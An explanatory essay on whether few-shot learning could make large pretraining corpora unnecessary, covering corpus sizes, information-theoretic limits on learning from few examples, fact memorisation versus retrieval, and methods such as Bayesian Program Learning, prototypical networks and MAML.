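# Whether few-shot learning could make large-scale training data unnecessary

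## The argument that a few examples could replace a large corpus

Few-shot learning means learning a new task or category from a handful of examples, usually between one and a few dozen. *What is Few-Shot Learning?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), contrasts it with older deep-learning methods, which typically need thousands or millions of labelled examples. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have widely shown this ability since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Some people have concluded that the enormous bodies of text developers train these models on may prove unnecessary.

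A current language model can apply a new notation after seeing two examples. Suppose someone invents a notation for describing objects and tells the model that `apples*3/red` means "three red apples" and `chairs*2/old` means "two old chairs". Asked what `lamps*5/green` means, the model answers "five green lamps". It can also turn "six broken cups" into `cups*6/broken`. Neither task requires changing anything inside the model. The two examples total a few dozen tokens, the units of text a language model reads, which average about three quarters of an English word.

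However, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained the model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens before anyone could ask it a question, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The answer about the lamps depends mostly on what the model learned from this kind of training, such as that 3 corresponds to "three", that English puts the number before the colour and both before the noun, and that a pattern shown twice will probably continue.

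### Pretraining and what comes after it

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The model begins with random parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and a training program feeds it a general body of text, called the corpus. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the program adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token a little more likely.

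The usual measure of progress is loss, the model's average surprise per token when predicting text held back from training. Lower loss means better predictions. If the model gave the true next token a probability *p*, the surprise is −log₂ *p* bits, so a probability of one half gives 1 bit and a probability of one eighth gives 3 bits.

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, which changes its parameters. In-context learning, as with the lamps, uses examples in the prompt and leaves the parameters unchanged. Sample efficiency is how well a system performs relative to the amount of data it was given, so a fivefold gain means the same performance from a fifth of the data.

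*K2-Horizon* (2026) documents a family of fully open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The developers pretrained the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, and they credit this stage with most of its knowledge and general language ability. They then trained it on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. After that came reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program scores the outcome, and fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens. The fine-tuning data is only about 2% of the size of the pretraining corpus, but it is still far more than a few examples.

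### One argument, three claims

The case for doing without the corpus runs roughly like this:

1. People learn new tasks from a few examples, without first reading trillions of words.
2. Language models now learn new tasks from a few examples too.
3. A system that can learn from a few examples has no need of a large corpus.
4. So developers can dispense with the large corpus.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which usually goes unstated. The evidence for premise 2 comes from models already trained on a large corpus. Similarly, a surgeon may learn a new stitch after watching it twice, but this doesn't show that medical school was unnecessary.

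The conclusion also sounds more plausible than it should because it runs together three claims of very different strength:

- **(a)** Once developers have pretrained a model, it needs only a few examples to take on a new task.
- **(b)** Pretraining itself could work with much less data.
- **(c)** No stage of building the system needs a large corpus.

Claim (a) is compatible with pretraining needing any amount of data, so someone could accept it and still expect corpora to keep growing. Claim (b) is a matter of degree, and even a great improvement in sample efficiency would leave (c) false. If DeepSeek could have reached the same performance with a tenth of the data, the corpus would still hold 3.3 trillion tokens.

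Testing claim (a) requires giving a pretrained model new tasks and counting how many examples it needs to do them well. It is hard to confirm that a task is new, because something similar may appear somewhere in the trillions of tokens the model was trained on, so invented notations are useful. The tasks should also cover many subjects, since a model that succeeds with lamps and chairs may not succeed with contract law.

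In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel doubts that (a) extends to professional skills. He says each such skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write example solutions and marking schemes, and the model then makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task in reinforcement learning. Patel is describing the industry and gives no measurements of how performance varies with the number of experts. If his description is broadly right, a model can pick up a format from two examples but still need a great many to do a job well.

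The natural way to test claim (b) is to train models from scratch on corpora of different sizes and find the smallest corpus that is enough to reach a given loss, or a given score on a range of tasks. The comparison should also account for how much computation each model used and where its data came from. A method that halves the data and multiplies the computation by ten may be well worth having, but it reduces one requirement by increasing another. The origin of the data matters because some of it may come from other models. About 10 trillion of the tokens behind the *K2-Horizon* models are synthetic, meaning that a model or program produced them. For the mathematics portion, the developers had two existing models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, write out solutions to about 250 million problems, which yielded some 1.2 trillion tokens. Those two models had themselves been through large-scale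 pretraining, so a new model trained only on their output would still depend a good deal on a large corpus, even though it had seen little human text directly.

Claim (c) therefore needs evidence of a system with broad abilities that was never trained on a large corpus, and whose data was not written, filtered or graded by any model that was. One clear example would be enough. A system that only sorts handwritten letters would count for little, because the dispute is about the corpora used to train general-purpose models.

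### What the early optimists wrote

People who wrote hopefully about "small data" mostly meant claim (a), as the better-argued articles make clear. *‘Small Data’ Are Also Crucial for Machine Learning* (Chahal, 2021), a Scientific American article, draws on research at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It finds transfer learning the most promising approach and treats the term as another name for fine-tuning. In this method, "you first train a model using a big data set" and then retrain it slightly on a smaller one. The article's main example is a team in Bangalore that used only 45 examples to train a model to locate kidneys in ultrasound images. The team started from a model already trained on ImageNet, a collection of millions of hand-sorted photographs. The article also warns that the method struggles when the two problems are too different, as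 in some medical imaging tasks.

The CSET report behind the article uses looser wording, describing its approaches as ones that "do not require massive datasets for training". For transfer learning, that is true only of the second step. The description is more accurate for Bayesian methods, another of the report's five categories, because the designer writes assumptions into the model by hand and so needs less data from the start.

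In a letter to readers titled *Building AI Systems No Longer Requires Much Data*, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and founder of the company Landing AI, urged them to move beyond "the stereotype that machine learning systems need a lot of data". Ng reports that Landing AI's customers had for years been building vision systems from dozens of labelled examples. The letter later adds that "the model did need a lot of data for training", though this was general text or images without labels. Companies therefore needed less of the labelled, task-specific data they used to have to collect themselves, but they still relied on a general corpus as large as ever, which somebody else had already assembled.

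The approach works for text, images and audio, where material on the web resembles whatever task a company may have. Ng did not think it worked for tables of figures, because a table of Titanic survivors probably has little in common with a firm's supply-chain records. On this account, a few examples suffice where the pretraining data already include similar material, so the letter is weak evidence for claims (b) and (c).

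### How large present corpora are

Developers of open models usually publish a token count. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives one for a Korean model, and *Kimi K2* (2025) gives one for a Chinese model. *OpenResearcher* (2026) reports the count for NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano. *GLM-5 Scales Up*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, reports the count for GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Model | Pretraining tokens (trillions) | Text at 4 bytes per token (terabytes) | Source |
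|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 8.2 | 33 | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 | 62 | *Kimi K2* |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 22 | 88 | *K2-Horizon* |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 25 | 100 | *OpenResearcher* |
| GLM-5 | 28.5 | 114 | *GLM-5 Scales Up* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 | 132 | *DeepSeek-V4* |

Four bytes per token is a rough average. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another Korean model, allows a closer estimate for DeepSeek's model because it includes a test of several tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) on the same samples of text. DeepSeek's tokenizer averaged 4.73 bytes per token for English, 4.20 for Chinese and 3.80 for computer code. At those rates, the corpus of 33 trillion tokens would come to about 125 terabytes (trillions of bytes) if it were all code and about 156 if it were all English. The real mixture presumably falls somewhere between. That much text would fit on half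 a dozen large hard drives. As English prose, it would be some 25 trillion words, or 250 million books of 100,000 words each.

These counts are only loosely comparable, partly because they depend on the tokenizer. Motif 3's developers put their corpus at 12.5 trillion tokens and estimate that any of the other tokenizers they tested would have made it more than 15 trillion. A count of training tokens can also include the same text more than once, so the terabytes measure the text processed in training, which may exceed the amount of distinct text. Patel's figure for the leading closed models is tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is about as precise as outsiders can be.

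### Why it would matter, and how much text there is

Smaller corpora would have several advantages. Training would cost less. *AI in 2030*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the computing cost of a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars and rising. Copyright disputes would be easier to avoid or settle. DeepSeek describes its pretraining corpus as public internet data plus licensed data, but The Decoder notes that the DeepSeek-V4 paper names no specific datasets or licence sources, so an author is unlikely to learn from it whether a particular book was included. Developers would also have less personal information to handle. The developers of A.X K2 replace e-mail addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before training, and Chahal has argued in an interview with CSET that small-data methods weaken the incentive to collect such information. Smaller corpora would also suit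 fields and languages that have no large one. The multilingual part of the *K2-Horizon* corpus covers 17 of the roughly 7,000 languages that people speak.

The last reason is that human text is finite. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Epoch AI, estimates that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

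Villalobos and colleagues base their estimate on Google's index, which they put at around 250 billion web pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. These central estimates give roughly 440 trillion tokens, while a simulation that accounts for the uncertainty in each factor gives a median of 510 trillion. They then reduce the total because much web text is of poor quality, assuming that developers can use only 10% to 40% of it without much harm to performance. They also multiply the stock by up to five because a model keeps learning from a second or third pass through the same text.

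In its later report, Epoch AI keeps the same range, 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, and finds that training corpora for frontier language models have been growing 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, corpora would grow from DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens to more than 300 trillion in a little over two years. The human-written part should grow more slowly, since much of the text in recent corpora is synthetic. Epoch AI expects synthetic data or images and video to keep training runs growing even if human-written text runs out.

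The same growth rate can be used to estimate the effect of claim (b). If sample efficiency rose tenfold and developers kept scaling at 2.7-fold a year, the gain would delay the shortage by about 2.3 years.

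## Why learning from few examples needs prior information

In the invented notation, the examples `apples*3/red` and `chairs*2/old` do not settle what `lamps*5/green` means. They fit both a rule that the number always gives the quantity and a rule that it gives the quantity up to four and means "many" from five upwards. People would find the second rule implausible, but not because of anything in the examples. A learner that answers "five green lamps" already favoured the first rule before it saw any examples. A learner's prior is whatever it brings to a task that makes some solutions more likely than others.

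### What examples leave open

The no-free-lunch theorems make this point precise. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a version for sorting items into classes, in which every possible way of labelling a finite set of items is equally likely. A learner sees the correct labels for some of the items and is scored on the rest. Averaged over all the labellings, every learning method does exactly as well as random guessing, which means 50% accuracy for yes/no labels.

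If every labelling is equally likely, the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the others, because for every labelling that fits the examples and gives "yes" to some unseen item, another fits them just as well and gives "no". Lattimore and Hutter point out that someone who reasoned this way would, after a thousand years of blue skies, think a green sky just as likely as a blue one tomorrow.

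Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* that general-purpose learning is possible, although some people cite these theorems as proof that it isn't and that each problem needs its own specially designed method. Almost all the labellings that the theorems average over are random noise, with no description shorter than a complete list, whereas real datasets are full of regularities. They tested this by feeding tables of figures on subjects such as airline delays into networks designed for photographs, and the networks still generalised well. A fairly mild preference for simple rules can apparently work in many unrelated subjects. The theorems show that learning without any prior is impossible, but not how much prior information a learner needs or how specialised it must be.

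### Counting the bits

Suppose a forager wants to learn which of 20 kinds of mushroom are edible. There are 2^20 (1,048,576) ways to sort them into edible and inedible, so identifying the right one takes 20 bits of information. A yes/no label carries at most one bit, because at best it eliminates half of the remaining candidates, so no method can be sure of the right sorting after fewer than 20 labelled examples. If every sorting is equally likely, a forager who has seen labels for 19 kinds is as uncertain about the twentieth as at the start.

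Now suppose a friend who knows mushrooms says that only eight of those million sortings are realistic. Three well-chosen examples can then identify the right one, because each halves the number of candidates. If each example eliminated only one candidate, it would take seven. The forager can learn from three examples instead of 20 only because the friend supplied the other 17 bits of information, which someone had to learn first.

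In practice examples often arrive at random, and a rule that is nearly right may be good enough. The standard bound for a finite set of hypotheses covers this case:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here *m* is the number of examples, *H* is the set of rules the learner considers, |*H*| is the number of rules in that set, and ln is the natural logarithm. ε is the error rate the learner will tolerate on new cases, and δ is the chance that an unlucky draw of examples makes the guarantee fail. The bound assumes that the true rule is in *H* and that the examples are independent draws from the same source as the later cases. With that many examples, there is at least a 1 − δ probability that every rule in *H* that fits them all has an error rate of at most ε.

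A rule with an error rate above ε fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and fits all *m* with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |*H*| such rules, so the probability that any of them fits all *m* examples is at most |*H*| × e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

If the forager accepts a 10% error rate and a 5% chance of bad luck, the formula gives 169 examples for the million sortings and 51 for the eight. These figures exceed the minimums of 20 and 3 because they are enough for any learner that fits its examples, even when the examples come at random. In each case, about 30 of the examples are needed to keep the chance of bad luck to 5%, and a better prior reduces only the rest.

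The formula treats all the rules in *H* alike. A related bound in Goldblum and colleagues' paper replaces ln|*H*| with ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the probability the learner gave to rule *h* before seeing any examples. A learner therefore needs fewer examples to get the same guarantee for a rule it gave a higher probability.

### The prior as part of a description

Bayes' rule gives the way to combine a prior with examples:

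P(h|D) = P(D|h) × P(h) / P(D)

P(h) is the prior probability of a rule *h*, P(D|h) is the probability of the data *D* if that rule is true, and P(h|D) is the probability of the rule once the data are in. P(D), the overall probability of the data, is the same for every rule, so it makes no difference to which rule comes out ahead. Taking −log₂ of the other two terms turns the product into a sum of bits:

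total description length = −log₂ P(h) − log₂ P(D|h)

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the rule under the prior. The second is how surprising the data are under that rule, calculated like a language model's loss but summed instead of averaged. The most probable rule is the one with the shortest total description.

For example, suppose a learner sees a run of labels that are all "yes". Its prior assigns 5 bits to the rule "each label is a coin flip" and 10 bits to "always yes". The coin-flip rule needs one more bit for each label, "always yes" needs none, and the learner favors the rule with the lower total. After three labels that is the coin-flip rule, with 8 bits against 10. After five labels the totals are equal, and after a thousand they are 1,005 and 10. A rule that listed all thousand labels would need no further bits to encode them, but it would take about 1,000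 bits to state. A better-matched prior makes the learner quicker: if it had assigned only 2 bits to "always yes", the learner would have favored that rule from the start. With a prior that assigned it 500 bits, the learner would have needed more than 495 labels.

The same accounting applies to language models. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) used Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 600 million parameters, to compress a megabyte of news articles published after the model's release. Excluding the model, the compressed articles took 0.80 bits per byte, against about 3.0 for the standard program gzip. But decompressing them also requires the model, and including it at one byte per parameter brings the total to about 4,800 bits per byte. Similarly, few-shot learning appears to need little data because the count of examples leaves out everything already in the parameters.

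The size of the parameters probably overstates the information in them, because many slightly different settings would work equally well. Their size is also justified if the model has enough uses. Greene estimates that with about 2.9 gigabytes of similar news to compress, the model would do better than zstd, another standard compressor, even with its parameters counted in the compressed size.

### The ideal learner and its price

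In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described what amounts to an ideal version of this method, now called Solomonoff induction. The learner considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. It gives a program of length *L* bits the weight 2^(−L), so shorter programs count for more, and predicts what comes next from the weighted combination of these programs.

Such a learner needs little data for simple regularities. If a 100-bit program produces a sequence of yes/no answers, the program starts with a weight of 2^(−100), which limits the learner's total surprise to 100 bits however long the sequence runs. Each wrong prediction adds at least one bit of surprise, so the learner makes at most 100 mistakes. The learner can therefore consider a vast number of hypotheses without needing vast amounts of data, provided that it gives simpler ones more weight and the true one is simple.

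The method requires unlimited computation. The learner would have to run every program to see which ones fit, but some programs run forever and there is no general way to identify them in advance, so no computer can carry out the method exactly. The choice of programming language also affects which programs are short. This matters little for long sequences but can matter a good deal for short ones, so the designer still has to choose a small part of the prior.

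Even a learner that always picks the simplest rule can go wrong with badly chosen examples. Lattimore and Hutter take the sixteen binary strings from 0000 to 1111 and label each with its first digit. If the learner sees only the eight strings that begin with 0, "always 0" is probably the simplest rule that fits, and it is wrong for the other eight. A random selection would very likely have revealed the real rule.

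*tufazip* (He, 2026) describes a compressor from the research company Tufa Labs that shows how far a practical system can go in this direction. The compressor was entered in Matt Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which ranks programs by how small they can make a billion bytes of Wikipedia, including the size of the decompression program. It gets the text down to 105,388,353 bytes, or about 0.84 bits per byte, which placed it second in September 2026.

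tufazip learns while it encodes. A Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, predicts the next token, and the program spends more bits on the token the more surprising it is. The network, which has 163 million parameters, also keeps updating those parameters on the text it has encoded. The decoder starts from the same parameters and repeats the same updates, so the compressed file never has to include the finished network. It does include a starting point, a smaller network of 34 million parameters that He trained beforehand and stored in 4.33 megabytes.

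That starting point accounts for about 4% of the total size. A network can therefore begin with a small prior and learn many regularities from a gigabyte of text, less than a hundred-thousandth of the corpus behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This takes considerable computation. For nncp, a similar program that led an earlier version of the ranking with 107,261,318 bytes, the benchmark lists a compression time equivalent to 2.8 days for the whole file. People also expect much more of a chatbot than predicting Wikipedia, which is all tufazip has to do.

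The network failed to predict the remaining 100 megabytes, roughly. A better network would reduce this amount, but some of it is names, dates and figures that no learner could have worked out from the preceding text.

### Skills and facts

General skills may have short descriptions, so a learner with a suitable prior could in principle acquire them from little data. Long addition, for example, takes a paragraph to explain and works for every pair of numbers. Arbitrary facts, such as a birth date that applies to only one person, must each be supplied separately.

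Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used artificial biographies to measure how much information such facts contain. They gave each imaginary person a random birth date from 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits of information. A random birth city, university, subject and employer bring the total to about 47 bits per person. The biographies also mention the city where the person works, but this is always the city of the employer's headquarters, so it adds no information once the learner knows where each firm is based. A learner can therefore infer a missing work city from a few colleagues' biographies, but could not infer a missing birth date even from 20 million others.

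Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on these biographies and calculated how much information each model retained. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Morris and colleagues later estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter, a figure Li (2026) cites in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*.

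Those rates apply to clean data. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, the models' capacity for the useful facts fell 20-fold, given 100 exposures to each fact. Putting a special marker, similar to a web address, in front of the useful passages reduced the drop to twofold.

The quantity of facts therefore does not explain why corpora are so large. Fourteen billion bits is 1.75 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that Wikipedia and the textbooks contain about 20 billion words, which is less than a thousandth of DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens. The need for repetition seems to be a large part of the explanation. A fact has to appear at least once to be learned, but the other 999 appearances are needed because of how current models learn, and a better algorithm might learn it without most of them.

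Real corpora mention some facts far more often than others, and models tend to answer questions about the frequently mentioned facts more accurately. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took trivia questions, such as where Dante was born, and counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer (Dante and Florence). BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000.

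Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with few relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the documents themselves cause the difference in accuracy.

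*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* gives reasons to doubt that more web text would solve the problem of learning rare facts. A fivefold increase usually brought small gains, and separately collected corpora covered much the same facts. Larger models do recall more, but the paper's fitted trend implies that BLOOM would need over 10^18 parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The exact number is unreliable because it is more than five million times BLOOM's actual size of 176 billion parameters.

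Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and accurate. For 16 of the models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, they fitted:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

*P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. α, β and γ are fitted constants. The two variables explain 60% of the variation across the four families of models, and 74% to 94% within a single family. The fit is fairly impressive given that *S* is only a stand-in for how often a topic appears in the training data, which most developers do not disclose.

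If skills are compressible and facts are not, better training methods should shrink the model needed for a skill but not the model needed for a set of facts. Li tested this with 1,400 questions about facts such as the founding year of an obscure museum, which takes about 9 bits to specify even after narrowing the range to five centuries. An earlier analysis had found that capability per parameter on general benchmarks doubles about every three and a half months, but newer models did no better on Li's questions than older ones of the same size. The trend over 100 models was +0.0013 a month, indistinguishable from zero, whereas the general rate of progress would have predicted +0.0129. Accuracy closely followed parameter count across 93 open models. Li's selection of questions may exaggerate this relationship with size, because Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model got right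 and a stronger one got wrong. The selection seems less likely to hide an improvement over time.

*HRM-Text* (2026) offers some support from the other side by reporting a compact model that does well on mathematics tests without the broad factual memory that comes from training on trillions of tokens.

### Looking facts up instead

One reply is that a model need not memorise facts it can look up, and looking facts up has worked well in several experiments. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose sharply, most of all for rare facts. Even three paragraphs from an ordinary keyword search helped.

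In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) built lookup into pretraining. They marked the facts in 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, moved them into a database, and excluded them from the loss, so the model learned to query the database instead of memorising the facts. They then had models write biographies and measured the share of statements that a trusted source supported. Their model with 382 million parameters scored 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for the same design without lookup and 34.0% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The comparison with Llama 2 slightly favours the small model, because it had trained only on Wikipedia and the test was about biographies.

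The facts moved from the model to a database, which is still part of the system. Another language model, itself pretrained at large scale, had to process the entire corpus to produce the database's 54.6 million entries. Somebody still has to collect the text, store it and search it for each question. Storage is cheap, and the database's owner can correct or delete an entry without retraining anything. But copyright disputes and the limited supply of human text would remain.

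A model also needs a fair amount of training before it can make good use of the text it retrieves. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on different amounts of web text and gave them searchable stores of different sizes. Retrieval was a poor substitute for pretraining until a model had trained on about 5 tokens per parameter, or 15 billion tokens for the largest. Beyond that point, each token in the store replaced several tokens of training, as measured by the probability the model gave to correct answers. The benefit levelled off quickly as the store grew, and a store with one token per parameter gave a median of 91% of the largest gain.

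Most of the gain, between 72% and 92% in the models where Singh and colleagues tested it, remained when the store contained only text the model had already trained on. The models had evidently not retained much of the information in that text. The study used a simple search method and fairly small models, so better retrieval might replace more training than it did here. Singh and colleagues conclude that retrieval complements pretraining and is not a uniform substitute for it.

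### Where a prior can come from

A system that learns from a few examples can get the rest of the information it needs from its design. Goldblum and colleagues found that even language models with random, untrained parameters assign higher probability to simple continuations of a sequence. In people, the genome presumably supplies some of this information. A designer can also encode specific knowledge by hand, though this becomes laborious for anything as varied as language.

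Earlier data can supply far more detailed prior information, as they do in pretraining. One account of in-context learning treats it as Bayesian inference with a prior that comes from the pretraining corpus. The earlier data must share some structure with the new task but need not resemble it closely.

Computation can also improve a learner's starting point by extracting more from the data it already has. A learner can find regularities it missed at first by comparing more hypotheses, rereading the same text or practising on problems it sets itself. This can replace further data when the answer already follows from what the learner has, as a theorem follows from axioms, but it cannot supply a fact that the data neither contains nor implies, such as a person's birth date.

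## Few-shot systems trained on small datasets

Some systems learn new tasks from a few examples without having been trained on an internet-scale corpus. Their developers trained them on thousands of handwritten letters, tens of thousands of photographs or about a thousand puzzles. Because these datasets are so small, it is fairly easy to tell how much of a system's ability came from training and how much its designers built in.

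### The standard test

Researchers usually measure few-shot learning with N-way K-shot classification, in which a learner must tell N classes apart after seeing K labelled examples of each. These N × K labelled examples form the support set. The learner then has to label further items from the same classes, which form the query set. A support set and its query set make up one episode, and the learner's score is its average accuracy over hundreds or thousands of episodes with different classes.

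In a 5-way 1-shot test on birds, the learner sees one labelled photograph of each of five species and then classifies new photographs of those species. Random guessing would give 20% accuracy, or 5% in a 20-way test.

A few-shot learner is tested on classes that are new to it, but it has usually trained on other classes from the same collection. If the test uses some of the bird species in a collection, the learner may have trained on hundreds of photographs of each of the other species. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026) criticise this practice in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* because someone with a real shortage of data rarely has a large labelled collection of nearly the same thing.

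Two datasets, Omniglot and miniImageNet, appear in most of the research. Omniglot has 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 different people. miniImageNet has 100 classes of 600 colour photographs each.

### Bayesian Program Learning

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, introduced both a few-shot learner for handwriting and a direct comparison with people. Their method, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents each character as a small program for drawing it. The model generates a character in four steps:

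1. It chooses the number of strokes, and the number of smaller pen movements in each stroke.
2. It chooses the movements from a library, with each choice depending on the one before, and gives each movement a shape and size.
3. It positions each stroke, either independently or at the start, at the end or along the length of an earlier one.
4. To produce a particular drawing, it adds some wobble to the strokes, shifts or slants the whole character slightly, and puts ink along the path.

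Every choice has a probability, so the model can calculate how likely any character and any drawing of it are:

P(ψ, θ, I) = P(ψ) × P(θ|ψ) × P(I|θ)

Here ψ is the character's program, θ is one way of carrying it out, and *I* is the resulting image. To learn a new character from a single image, BPL searches for programs that could have produced the image and keeps the most probable ones. It then refits those programs to each candidate image and chooses the candidate they explain best.

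In the main test, 40 people and BPL each saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, BPL 3.3%, and an ordinary deep network for images 13.5%. People could probably have done somewhat better, since they answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate. BPL could also draw new examples of a character it had seen once. When judges had to say which of two sets of drawings came from the machine, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

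Before the test, BPL had trained on 964 characters from 30 other alphabets, including recordings of the pen strokes. From these it learned details such as which movements are common and how much people's drawings vary. But its designers had already built in the idea that a character consists of strokes, made up of smaller movements that a pen makes in order. When Lake and colleagues restricted the model to a single stroke per character, its error rate rose to 14.0%.

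The built-in structure also greatly reduced how much earlier training data the model needed. When Lake and colleagues retrained it on two sets of only five alphabets each, its error rates were 4.3% and 4.0%. The ordinary network's error rates rose to 24.0% and 22.3%.

BPL therefore handles new alphabets with little difficulty, provided they are handwritten. All five tasks in the study used handwritten characters. A photograph of a dog has no pen strokes to recover, so someone would have to design another model for photographs.

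### Prototypical networks

*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) describes a method with much less built-in knowledge. It uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be treated as a point in space. Training should place images of the same class near one another, even for classes that were not in the training data.

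The network first embeds the support images. The average of the points for each class is that class's prototype:

c_k = (1/K) × Σ f(x_i)

Here *f* is the network, the x_i are the support images of class *k*, and *K* is the number of them. For a query image *x*, the method measures the squared distance *d* from f(x) to every prototype and converts the distances into probabilities with a function called softmax:

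p(class k | x) = exp(−d(f(x), c_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(f(x), c_j))

Suppose a 3-way 2-shot episode uses embeddings with just two numbers. The two cats land at (1, 2) and (3, 2), the two dogs at (5, 1) and (5, 3), and the two birds at (2, 5) and (2, 7). The prototypes are then (2, 2) for cats, (5, 2) for dogs and (2, 6) for birds. A query image lands at (3, 3):

| Class | Prototype | Squared distance | exp(−distance) | Probability |
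|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 2) | 2 | 0.1353 | 95.2% |
| Dog | (5, 2) | 5 | 0.0067 | 4.7% |
| Bird | (2, 6) | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.03% |

The method therefore labels the image a cat. To learn a new class, it only averages the embeddings of that class's examples, without changing the network's parameters. The hard part is getting an embedding in which these averages are useful, which is the purpose of the earlier training. The training program draws episodes from the training classes, measures the probability the network assigns to the correct label of each query, and adjusts the network to raise it. This is a form of meta-learning, or training on many small tasks so that the system learns new tasks quickly.

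For Omniglot, Snell and colleagues trained a network on 1,200 characters, rotating each by 90, 180 and 270 degrees to make 4,800 classes. The network then scored 98.8% on 5-way 1-shot episodes and 96.0% on 20-way 1-shot episodes. Accuracy was lower on photographs. After training on 64 classes of miniImageNet, or 38,400 photographs, the network scored 49.4% with one example per class and 68.2% with five.

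Omniglot scores depend a good deal on how closely the test resembles the training. In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) retrained a prototypical network for their original task, in which all 20 characters come from one alphabet and are harder to tell apart. Trained on the original 30 alphabets, the network had an error rate of 13.7%, compared with 4.0% on the version that Snell and colleagues used. Trained on five alphabets, its error rate was about 30%, roughly seven times that of BPL.

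Galan-Cuenca and colleagues measured how accuracy changes when the training images come from another field. They tested three similar methods, including prototypical networks, on eight collections covering handwriting, musical notation, medical scans and photographs. Compared with no earlier training, earlier training on other classes from the same collection raised accuracy by an average of 33.4 percentage points, while training on a different collection raised it by 23.8 points.

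Even quite unrelated images are therefore useful, but the choice of collection matters. On Omniglot's 20-way 5-shot test, the average score after training elsewhere was 53.8%, and it ranged from 45.5% to 72.6% depending on the source. The best source did better than Omniglot's own training characters, which gave 61.7%. (These scores are not comparable with those of Snell and colleagues, because the study standardised the images and training to compare collections.)

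The earlier images didn't need labels either. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues treated each unlabelled image as its own class and used slightly distorted copies as further examples. This gave almost the same gain as training with labels, 27.7 points compared with 28.0.

### MAML

Prototypical networks can only sort things into classes. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) proposed a more general method, MAML, which works for any model that learns by gradient descent. Gradient descent is the usual training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that reduces its error. MAML optimizes the starting parameters so that the model can learn a new task in a step or two of gradient descent on a few examples.

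Training has an inner and an outer update. In the inner update, the model starts from the shared parameters θ and takes a step on the few examples from task *i*:

θ'_i = θ − α ∇L_i(θ)

L_i is the error on task *i*, ∇L_i(θ) is its gradient, and α is the step size. The program then tests the adapted parameters θ'_i on fresh examples from the same task. The outer update changes the shared starting point to reduce the errors that remain after adaptation, added up over a batch of tasks:

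θ ← θ − β ∇_θ Σ_i L_i(θ'_i)

β is the outer step size. The gradient is taken with respect to θ, the parameters before adaptation, so the outer update has to account for how a change in the starting point would have altered the inner step. Leaving out that part of the calculation saved about a third of the computation and made almost no difference to accuracy.

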